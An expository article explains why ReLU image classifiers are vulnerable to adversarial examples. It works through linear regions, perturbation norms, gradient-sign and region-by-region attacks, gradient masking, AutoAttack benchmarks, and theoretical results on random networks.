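# Why ReLU networks are exposed to adversarial examples, and what can be done about it

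## ReLU networks, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Such networks recognise images very well, but an attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference and the network misclassifies it, often with high confidence. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Image recognition guides vehicles, supports medical decisions and controls access to buildings, so researchers have spent more than a decade studying what causes this weakness and how to remove it. Some explanations involve ReLU itself, while others involve the training, the data or the large number of pixels, which ReLU networks have in common with other networks.

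### What a ReLU network computes

An image enters the network as a list x of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b and applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function, to every entry of the result. A ReLU layer outputs max(0, Wx + b), entry by entry. Each entry is the output of one unit, which is active if that output is positive. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. The last layer has no activation function and gives one score, or logit, per class. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie.

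Before about 2010, most networks used S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose slope is almost zero at both ends. Training passes slopes backwards through the layers, multiplying them along the way. In a deep network, the product of many small slopes is close to zero, so the early layers barely learn. An active ReLU has slope 1, so it doesn't shrink this product, and computing it takes only a comparison with zero. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) dates the spread of ReLU and functions like it to work from 2010 and 2011. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition in 2012, used ReLU in all its hidden layers.

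ReLU is straight on either side of zero, and this makes the whole network easy to describe once one knows which units are active. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂. For a given input, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Then max(0, W₁x + b₁) equals D(W₁x + b₁), and so

f(x) = W₂DW₁x + W₂Db₁ + b₂ = W_x x + b_x.

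The matrix W_x and the constant b_x depend on the input only through which units are active, so the network is exactly affine (linear plus a constant) as long as the same units are active. The same argument holds with more layers, each of which adds its own matrix D. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that share one pattern of active units. Each unit adds one linear inequality to the description of a region, so the regions are convex with flat sides.

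The number of linear regions matters because a perturbation may move an input from one region into another. The maximum number grows exponentially with depth, but typical networks seem to stay far below it. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. The average distance to the nearest region boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, so in a large network the next region is still close.

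A toy network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand, and later sections return to it:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5.

With two classes, a single score f is enough, and its sign determines the class. At the point (2, 1), the weighted sums are 3 and 1, both units are active, and f = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. At (1, 1.2), the sums are 2.2 and −0.2, only the first unit is active, and f = 2.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.7. Both points belong to the positive class, but a different affine formula applies at each. The network has four linear regions.

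| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Active units | f in this region |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | both | 2·x2 − 0.5 |
| positive | negative | first only | x1 + x2 − 0.5 |
| negative | positive | second only | −x1 + x2 − 0.5 |
| negative | negative | none | −0.5 |

The decision boundary f = 0 is a line with one bend, at (0.25, 0.25). To the right of the bend it is horizontal, at x2 = 0.25, and to the left it rises along x1 + x2 = 0.5.

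### Small changes and how to measure them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example, which sets a numerical limit on how much an image may be altered. Given an image that the classifier gets right, a second image is an adversarial example if its pixel values are valid, its distance from the original is at most ε, and the classifier assigns it to another class. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

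Distance here nearly always means the l-infinity norm or the l2 norm of the change to the image. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε may alter every pixel at once by up to ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so every altered pixel counts toward the budget.

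The best attack can depend on the norm. At (1, 1.2) in the toy network, lowering both coordinates by 0.85 reaches the boundary, with an l-infinity norm of 0.85 and an l2 norm of 1.20. Lowering x2 alone by 0.95 also reaches it, and both norms are then 0.95. The first change is therefore the better attack under the l-infinity norm, and the second is better under the l2 norm.

Researchers have settled on a few budgets for real images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, it uses 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 in l-infinity. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so moving all of them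 by 8/255 gives a change with an l2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. The budgets are conventions, meant to be small enough that the true class stays the same. Croce and colleagues describe robustness within them as necessary but not sufficient.

### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the phenomenon and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took an image, chose a wrong class and searched for the change with the smallest l2 norm that made the network output that class. They could not compute the exact minimum, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every image they tried in every network they studied. They altered a range of pictures that AlexNet had recognised correctly so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images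 was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than two brightness steps.

Random noise harms accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Changes designed for one network also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits in two, trained networks on each half, and enlarged the adversarial changes made for the first half's networks to size 0.1. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of one set of altered digits and 22% of another, compared with 2.7% under noise of the same size. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run.

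To see how a tiny change could grow so much through the network, they looked at the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. In symbols, it is the smallest L for which ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ holds for every x and r. ReLU has L = 1, so it never enlarges a difference, and the magnification has to come from the weights. A ReLU layer's constant is at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix W stretches any vector, and the product of these factors over all layers is an upper bound on the network's constant. For AlexNet, the eight layer bounds lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product, leaving out the normalisation layers, is roughly 790,000.

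A bound that large does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough bound would rule them out, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out. The toy network's l2 constant is 2, the steepest slope in any of its four regions. The score at (2, 1) is 1.5, so it cannot fall to zero at an l2 distance of less than 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the boundary is exactly that far away. At (1, 1.2) the guaranteed distance is 1.7/2 = 0.85, but the boundary is 0.95 away.

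### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right without any attack. Robust accuracy is meant to be the share it gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute that directly for a network of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified gives a lower bound, which is often far below the true figure.

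Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and all the weights. This attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs.

A gradient attack can fail even on the toy network. An attacker starting at (1, 1.2) with an l2 budget of 1 finds a gradient of (1, 1), lowers both coordinates equally and reaches about (0.29, 0.49), where f is still 0.29. The gradient there has the same direction, and further steps that way would exceed the budget, so the attack fails. It misses (1, 0.2), which is within the budget and where f is −0.1, because that point is in the neighbouring linear region, which has a different slope. At (−2, 0), no unit is active, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction, although adding 1.3 to both coordinates would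 flip the class.

Gradient masking makes a model look robust because gradient-based attacks fail, even though adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced this category and showed how to get around it. The attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, finds adversarial examples for the substitute, and uses them against the target.

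Masking turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on gradients that were broken, random or vanishing. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part. The symptoms of masking they listed include a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information, and an attack falling short of 100% success when the budget is unlimited.

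Masking can happen unintentionally. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it brings the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a case of masking in a defence by Pang and colleagues. The network kept 89.48% accuracy against a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% against the same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.

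Checklists did not solve the problem. The best known, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), came with a warning that its items were neither necessary nor sufficient, and Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow such guidelines could end up with unreliable numbers. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed suite with nothing for the user to tune. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

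- projected gradient descent, an iterative gradient attack, with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss
- the same attack with the loss that ignores the scale of the logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and so does not care whether they are masked

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic defended models. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. These results, more than any theoretical guarantee, made AutoAttack a standard test, and RobustBench adopted it.

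AutoAttack is only a set of attacks, so a stronger attack may still lower the robust accuracy it reports. For one model in RobustBench, whose own paper had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack reported 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered this to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack beats the white-box attacks by more than a small margin. RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, because no standard test is reliable for them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) objected that AutoAttack's results don't show whether a defence is strong or the attack is weak, and that rankings based on a single budget are unstable. When they varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

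Even so, the numbers are far more trustworthy than those of 2018, and they show that models with defences still lose much of their accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles RobustBench data with entries up to 2024. In that data, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The average over 98 such models, all with defences, is 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. The accuracy of an ordinary network typically drops to about zero under attack.

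### Three claims about ReLU

Showing that ReLU networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples takes different evidence from showing that ReLU causes the vulnerability, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

That ReLU networks are vulnerable is not in doubt. AlexNet was the first large example.

The 2013 experiments do not show whether ReLU networks are more vulnerable than other networks. The MNIST models that Szegedy and colleagues attacked were linear classifiers and sigmoid networks, and none used ReLU. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 caused errors in the two plain sigmoid networks, and 0.062 did so in the linear classifier with the lowest training error, so the weakness does not require ReLU. A fair comparison would change the activation function and hold the data, the architecture, the training and the budget fixed. It would also need a strong attack, because sigmoid units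 have almost no slope at their flat ends. This can mask gradients, and a weak attack could then make a sigmoid network look safer than it is.

The idea that piecewise linearity exposes ReLU networks to adversarial examples goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they argued that the primary cause was the "linear nature" of neural networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. They used this idea to derive the fast gradient sign method, a fast one-step attack. Their explanation could be right even if ReLU networks are no more vulnerable than others, since other networks may also behave almost linearly over short distances. ReLU networks could also be more vulnerable for some other reason, such as training leading them to a more fragile solution.

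## How small pixel changes add up in a piecewise-linear network

The output of a linear function with many inputs can change a lot even when each input changes only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this fact. It applies directly to a ReLU network, which is exactly affine inside each linear region.

### Adding up aligned changes

Let f be the score that decides between two classes. With more than two classes, f is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one rival. Inside a linear region, f has a fixed slope gᵢ for every pixel value, and these slopes together form the gradient g. A change δ that stays inside the region shifts the score by exactly

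f(x + δ) − f(x) = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker may set each δᵢ separately to anything between −ε and ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε wherever the slope is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. All n terms then have the same sign, and the score falls by

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the shift in the output as εmn, where ε is the limit on how much each pixel can change, m is the average size of a slope, and n is the number of pixels. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit for each pixel stays the same.

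A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Suppose every slope has size 0.001, so taking one value from black to full brightness moves the score by only 0.001. If each value can change by at most 1/255, a single brightness step, the aligned change shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59.

If the attacker instead picks the signs at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. It is 0.001/255 × √150,528, or about 0.0015, which is 388 times smaller than the shift from the aligned pattern. Only about one random pattern in 10,000 would shift the score by even a hundredth as much as the aligned one. This is why the networks of 2013 tolerated noise far larger than the adversarial changes that fooled them.

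Whether a shift of 0.59 flips the class depends on how large the original score was. Much of the later dispute about the linear explanation concerns this question.

### The fast gradient sign method

In practice, the attacker usually raises the loss J, the measure of error that training reduces. For a small change η, the loss is approximately linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · η.

The reasoning about signs applies again, and the best change within the l-infinity budget is

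η = ε sign(∇J(x)),

where ∇J(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backward pass through the network, whereas the search of 2013 ran an expensive optimisation for each image.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They also attacked maxout networks, which are piecewise linear like ReLU networks because each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST, with the same budget, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A budget of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, but people can still read the altered digits because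 the originals are almost pure black and white. On ImageNet, ε = 0.007 changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a deep network, for the photograph they showed.

If random signs cancel, training on randomly perturbed digits should hardly help against aligned changes. In a control experiment in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a maxout network trained with random noise of ±0.25 on each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits. The paper also plots all ten logits as an image of a 4 is moved step by step along the attack direction. The curves consist of visibly straight pieces, and the wrong prediction holds over a wide range of step sizes, which is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets.

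The linear view may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same data, one aligned change should fool them all in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on adversarial digits made for a deep maxout network. When both models misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near a particular point in input space, the figure was 54.3%. Linear behaviour therefore explains many of the shared mistakes, though not all of them.

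This explanation also covers networks that don't use ReLU. Goodfellow and colleagues listed ReLU and maxout among the designs that were deliberately made nearly linear so they would be easy to train. They added that sigmoid networks are carefully tuned for the same reason, so that their units operate mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle of the curve. In their view, this near-linearity made all these networks easy to fool.

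### The distance to the decision boundary

The same algebra gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary. The attacker needs a shift of −f(x). A change of l2 length r can shift the score by at most r‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient, and it achieves this only by pointing straight along the gradient. As long as the change stays inside the linear region, the l2 distance to the boundary is therefore

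|f(x)| / ‖g‖.

For the l-infinity norm, the sum of the absolute slopes replaces ‖g‖ in the denominator.

At (2, 1) in the toy network, f is 1.5 and the gradient is (0, 2), so the formula gives 0.75. This is the true distance to the decision boundary because the path there stays in the same linear region.

At (1, 1.2), f is 1.7 and the gradient is (1, 1), whose length is √2. The formula gives 1.20, which is the l2 distance to a score of zero when both coordinates are lowered equally. Lowering x2 alone gives a shorter path because it crosses a kink. The score falls at slope 1 until x2 reaches 1, where the second unit becomes active and the slope doubles. Removing the remaining score of 1.5 takes another 0.75, for a total distance of 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95.

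The formula can err in both directions, and where the gradient is zero it gives no usable answer.

| Point | f | Gradient | Distance by the formula | True l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 2) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1.2) | 1.7 | (1, 1) | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| (0.1, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 2) | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| (−2, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 0) | infinite | 1.77 |

At (0.1, 0), the formula gives too short a distance to the boundary, because the straight path enters a region with a different slope before the score reaches zero. The nearest boundary point is the bend at (0.25, 0.25).

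### Searching region by region

An attacker who knows the weights can avoid these errors by treating each linear region separately. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, turned this into a practical attack. Pick a linear region, a rival class l and the correct class c. In that region the logits are exactly Vx + a, so the attack looks for the δ with the smallest l2 norm such that

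- the rival wins, (V_l − V_c) · (x + δ) + a_l − a_c ≥ 0, where V_l and V_c are the rows of V for the two classes
- x + δ lies in the region, which means one linear inequality for each hidden unit
- x + δ is a valid image.

Minimising a squared length under linear inequalities is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves exactly. Minimising the l-infinity norm instead gives a linear programme, which is also solvable. The attacker repeats this for every rival class and keeps the smallest change.

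For the toy network, solving four small programmes, one per region, gives the exact distance from (1, 1.2) to the other class. The closest point of that class is 1.20 away in the starting region, 0.95 away in the region where both units are active, and 1.56 away in each of the other two. The exact distance is the smallest of these, 0.95.

A real network has far too many regions for this. Croce and Hein also could not simply move from one region to the next along the boundary, because the best point in a region usually lies where several of its flat sides meet, and the number of neighbouring regions at such a corner grows exponentially with the number of sides meeting there.

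They therefore sampled regions. Their attack starts from the result of a fast existing method, solves the programme in the region that contains the original image, and then draws random points and solves it in the regions where those points fall. Some points lie close to the best change found so far. Others lie around changes up to 1.5 times as long, so that the search doesn't get stuck in one place. In 17 of 18 experiments, the attack found smaller changes than the attack of Carlini and Wagner, the strongest at the time, though at most 9% smaller. The gain is modest, but the attack also computes the regions from the weights instead of following the gradient of the loss, so defences that merely spoil that gradient are less effective against it.

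### What makes the slopes large

The distance formula has the score on top and the slope underneath, so an input is exposed when its slope is large for its score. For a network with L hidden layers, the slopes inside a region are

W_x = W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

a product of the weight matrices with the diagonal matrices D between them. The entries of D are the slopes of the activation function, so an active ReLU passes a change on at full size and an inactive one blocks it.

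In a sigmoid network, the entries of D are never larger than 1/4, the slope of the sigmoid at its steepest point. Ignoring the weights, five sigmoid layers multiply a change by at most (1/4)⁵, or 1/1,024. With the same weights, a sigmoid network would be much less sensitive than a ReLU network.

But sigmoid and ReLU networks do not end up with the same weights. For a sigmoid unit near the middle of its curve, weights four times as large fully cancel the factor of 1/4, and training has to enlarge the weights anyway for the network's scores to separate the classes. The limit of 1/4 did not protect the sigmoid networks of 2013. Sigmoid units at the flat ends of their curves would still block changes, as inactive ReLUs do, but networks with many such units are hard to train. Capping ReLU from above, which a later section examines, is an attempt to recover some of this blocking.

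A large slope doesn't by itself make a network vulnerable, because scaling up all the logits equally increases the score and its slopes in proportion and doesn't move the decision boundary.

Depth might seem to make things worse, because each further layer adds a factor to the product, as in the layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, worked out how large the Lipschitz constant really is before training, when the weights are still random. They drew the weights from a variant of the standard initialisation, which keeps the squared length of a signal the same on average from layer to layer. For d inputs, L hidden layers and all constants b set to zero, they proved that with high probability

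- the l-infinity Lipschitz constant is of order d · √ln(eL)
- the l2 Lipschitz constant is of order √d · √ln(eL).

"Of order" means that the true value lies between two fixed multiples of the expression. The depth factor grows slowly, from 1 for one hidden layer to 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors gives a bound that grows much faster. A wide square layer with these weights can stretch some vector by a factor of about 2.8, so the bound for ten such layers is about 33,000. This bound is so much larger because the direction that one layer stretches most is generally not the direction that the next layer stretches most.

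The factor d in the l-infinity result arises for the same reason as in the linearity argument. Dirksen and colleagues found that the Lipschitz constant behaves like the sum of the absolute values of d independent standard normal numbers, apart from the slowly growing factor for depth, so a random deep ReLU network resembles a linear function with d random slopes. This constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, not the slope near a given image. The next section covers separate proofs that random networks are nearly linear near a given image.

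The theorem requires the width to exceed a constant times dL⁶ ln(eL). For an image with 150,528 values and ten hidden layers, that is about 500 billion units per layer if the unknown constant is 1. If the constants b are random and nonzero, the lower bounds still hold, but the l-infinity upper bound loosens to d(√L + √ln N), where N is the width. Training changes the weights, and Dirksen and colleagues left trained ReLU networks to future work. Their theorem shows that depth need not make a ReLU network's slopes explode, but it doesn't give the slopes of a trained classifier.

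### High confidence far from the data

Piecewise linearity also affects a network's confidence far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network almost always gives one class a confidence close to 1 if the input is far enough away. The confidence in class k is the softmax of the logits, e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r. This effect is easy to confuse with sensitivity to small changes, but it is a separate consequence of piecewise linearity.

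Their theorem assumes that the logits in each linear region are Vx + a and that no region's V has two identical rows, so no two classes have exactly the same slopes there. Under these assumptions, for almost every input x, the network's confidence in some class at αx approaches 1 as the number α grows without bound.

The proof uses the fact that the regions are convex and finite in number, so a ray from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, every logit is an affine function of α. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the gap between the leading logit and the others grows linearly with α, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. Such ties occur only in rare directions, which the words "almost every" exclude.

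In the toy network, the confidence in the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is 0.82 at (2, 1). At (20, 10), in the same direction, f is 19.5 and the confidence differs from 1 by about three billionths. The network also has a region where the theorem's condition fails. Outward from (−2, 0), no unit becomes active, so f stays at −0.5 and the confidence in the negative class stays at 0.62. Hein and colleagues consider such a failure very unlikely for any given outer region of a normally trained network, and where it does occur, it exempts only the inputs in that region.

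This property sets ReLU networks apart from some alternatives. The outputs of sigmoid units lie between 0 and 1, so a network with a sigmoid last hidden layer has bounded logits, and its confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. For RBF networks, Hein and colleagues proved that confidence becomes nearly uniform across the classes as inputs move far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same contrast in 2014, when they fed Gaussian noise to models trained on MNIST and counted any confidence above 50% in a digit class as an error. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the noise inputs, a linear classifier on 59.8% and an RBF network on none.

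The theorem concerns a different problem from adversarial examples, however. An adversarial example lies close to a real image and has a clear correct class, while the theorem covers inputs arbitrarily far away, which may not resemble anything. A network with very gentle slopes could withstand every change within a realistic budget and still become certain of its answer far enough away. Conversely, the sigmoid networks of 2013 had bounded logits and were easy to fool. Hein and colleagues called adversarial examples a "related but different" problem and noted that the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. When they trained networks to be uncertain about noise images, though, the networks in some cases also became less confident on adversarial examples.

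### Does the attack stay in one linear region?

The linearity argument is exact inside a linear region, but a real attack may cross many regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how many in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Their algorithm, EXACTLINE, takes two inputs and finds every point on the straight line between them where the network switches from one affine formula to another. It works layer by layer, computing where each unit's weighted sum passes through zero. This is feasible on a single line even for networks with more than 60,000 units.

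Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to versions that the fast gradient sign method had altered and the network misclassified. These lines crossed many linear regions. If an image and its adversarial version shared a region, the line between them would stay inside it. The lines also crossed more regions than lines of the same length in random directions, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10 for ordinarily trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

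They also conceded that this assumption was stronger than the explanation required. A network with many regions could still be nearly linear if the slopes barely changed between them. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line and found an average difference of more than 250%. For these networks, the gradient at the image poorly describes the function between the image and its adversarial version.

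This rules out a literal reading of the linear explanation, but it is weaker evidence against the arithmetic behind it. The total change in the score is the sum of the changes over the pieces of the line, and it depends only on the slope in the direction of the attack, so the rest of the gradient can vary greatly without affecting it. In the toy network, for example, the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (0, 2) as x2 falls from 1.2 to 0.25 at x1 = 1. The difference between the two gradients is as long as the original gradient, a change of 100%, yet the score falls faster after the kink than before it. Moreover, Sotoudeh and Thakur used only lines on which the attack had succeeded, so one step along the sign of the original gradient had fooled the network in every case, even though the gradient changed greatly on the way.

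They also found that networks trained to resist attack mostly had fewer linear regions along the lines they examined, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are "too linear". On CIFAR-10, for lines in the attack direction, the ordinary network had a median of 3.37 times as many regions as a network trained with DiffAI, a method that optimises provable robustness, and 1.48 times as many as one trained against projected gradient descent. On MNIST, however, the ordinary network had only 0.88 times as many as the network trained against projected gradient descent. If robust networks tend to be more linear around an image, linearity itself cannot be what makes networks vulnerable, since a linear function with a gentle slope is very robust.

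### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged another part of the argument. They observed that the shift in the score does grow with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the ratio between them stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of values by 51, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both made 2.7% errors, and the enlarged digits were no easier to attack. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits required changes with an l2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases if spread evenly.

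The example with 150,528 slopes of size 0.001 shows when this objection holds. Suppose the boundary passes through the uniformly grey image, and each pixel differs from mid-grey by 0.25 in the direction of its slope. The score is then about 38, so the attacker's shift of 0.59 is negligible. Reaching the boundary takes a change of 0.25 in every pixel, which erases the picture. If the slopes instead have random signs, unrelated to the picture, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is then typically about 0.2, and a shift of 0.59 is more than enough to cross the boundary. High dimension helps the attacker if the changes can be aligned with the slopes and the image is poorly aligned with them. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits mostly repeated the information in the small ones, so the alignment between image and weights stayed the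 same. Their experiment shows that adding pixels is not enough to create the weakness, but not that the number of pixels never matters.

They also constructed a case in which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Moving an image to the decision boundary by the shortest path turned its right half grey, and moving it further in the same direction produced a real image of the other class. Linearity and high dimension together are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

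Their own account depends on the direction in which the boundary lies. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The boundary can tilt towards a direction with little variation, and the classifier will still label nearly all the images as it did before.

A classifier with two inputs, x1 and x2, shows the effect. Let one class lie at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), so that x2 never varies in the data. The scores f = x1 and f = x1 + 10·x2 both equal 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so both classify the data perfectly, and testing them on the data would not reveal any difference. Under the first score, each point is at distance 1 from the boundary. Under the second, the gradient is (1, 10) and the distance is 1/√101, or about 0.1, so a change about a tenth as large is enough to fool the classifier.

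Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. They calculated that tilting a boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications if the data's variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of its variance in the other direction.

In their experiments, overfitting produced the tilt. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise and trained linear classifiers again. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, the tilt was 3% of a right angle. Without it, the classifier fitted even the noise images perfectly, and the tilt was 97%. Barely perceptible, grainy changes, much like those that fool deep networks, then fooled the unregularised classifier. On handwritten 3s and 7s, the tilt rose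 from 5% to 92% of a right angle as they weakened the regularisation, and test errors were lowest at intermediate strengths.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear equivalent of tilting causes adversarial examples in deep networks, but they did not demonstrate it. They also acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively against it. Tanay later wrote in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that the simple picture does not apply to state-of-the-art networks, whose boundaries are too convoluted to show in a single plane. The hypothesis also has to explain transfer, because it is not obvious why networks trained on different images would make the same mistakes if each overfits its own images.

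The tilting and linearity arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests, since both depend on the ratio of score to slope. A tilted boundary has large slopes in directions that contribute almost nothing to the score of real images, and an attacker can fully exploit those slopes. Despite the objections, many small, aligned pixel changes can still add up to a large change in score. The local distance formula also still works as an estimate, though it fails when the change crosses a kink. The objections do refute the claims that linearity and high dimension are enough on their own to explain adversarial examples, and that an image and its adversarial version share a linear region. ReLU contributes by passing changes on at full size, but the weights determine how large the slopes are compared with the score, and a sigmoid network with certain weights can be just as fragile.

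## Why even random networks have adversarial examples

Even when a neural network's weights are random, a tiny, well-chosen change to its input almost always flips its output. Since 2020, theorists have proved this for a growing range of networks. They study random networks partly because training usually starts from one, with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Random networks also isolate the effect of the architecture, because neither training data nor overfitting can explain the fragility of an untrained network.

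In most of these proofs, the network has two classes, a single score f and no constants b. A random network has no correct answers, so an adversarial example for an input x is a nearby input whose score has the opposite sign. The proofs fix a nonzero x before the weights are drawn, and show that such an input exists with high probability when x has a large number of coordinates d.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) is the first paper in the series. Earlier proofs had shown that every classifier must have adversarial examples for certain data distributions. The 2020 result holds for any distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham consider these distributions the interesting ones, since people recognise images without being fooled.

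### How far away the other class is

A random linear function f(x) = w · x already shows the effect. If each of the d weights has variance 1/d, then w has a length of about 1. If the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, the score f is a standard normal number, typically about 1 in size. The distance from x to the boundary is |f|/‖w‖, which is also about 1, or about 1/√d of the input's norm.

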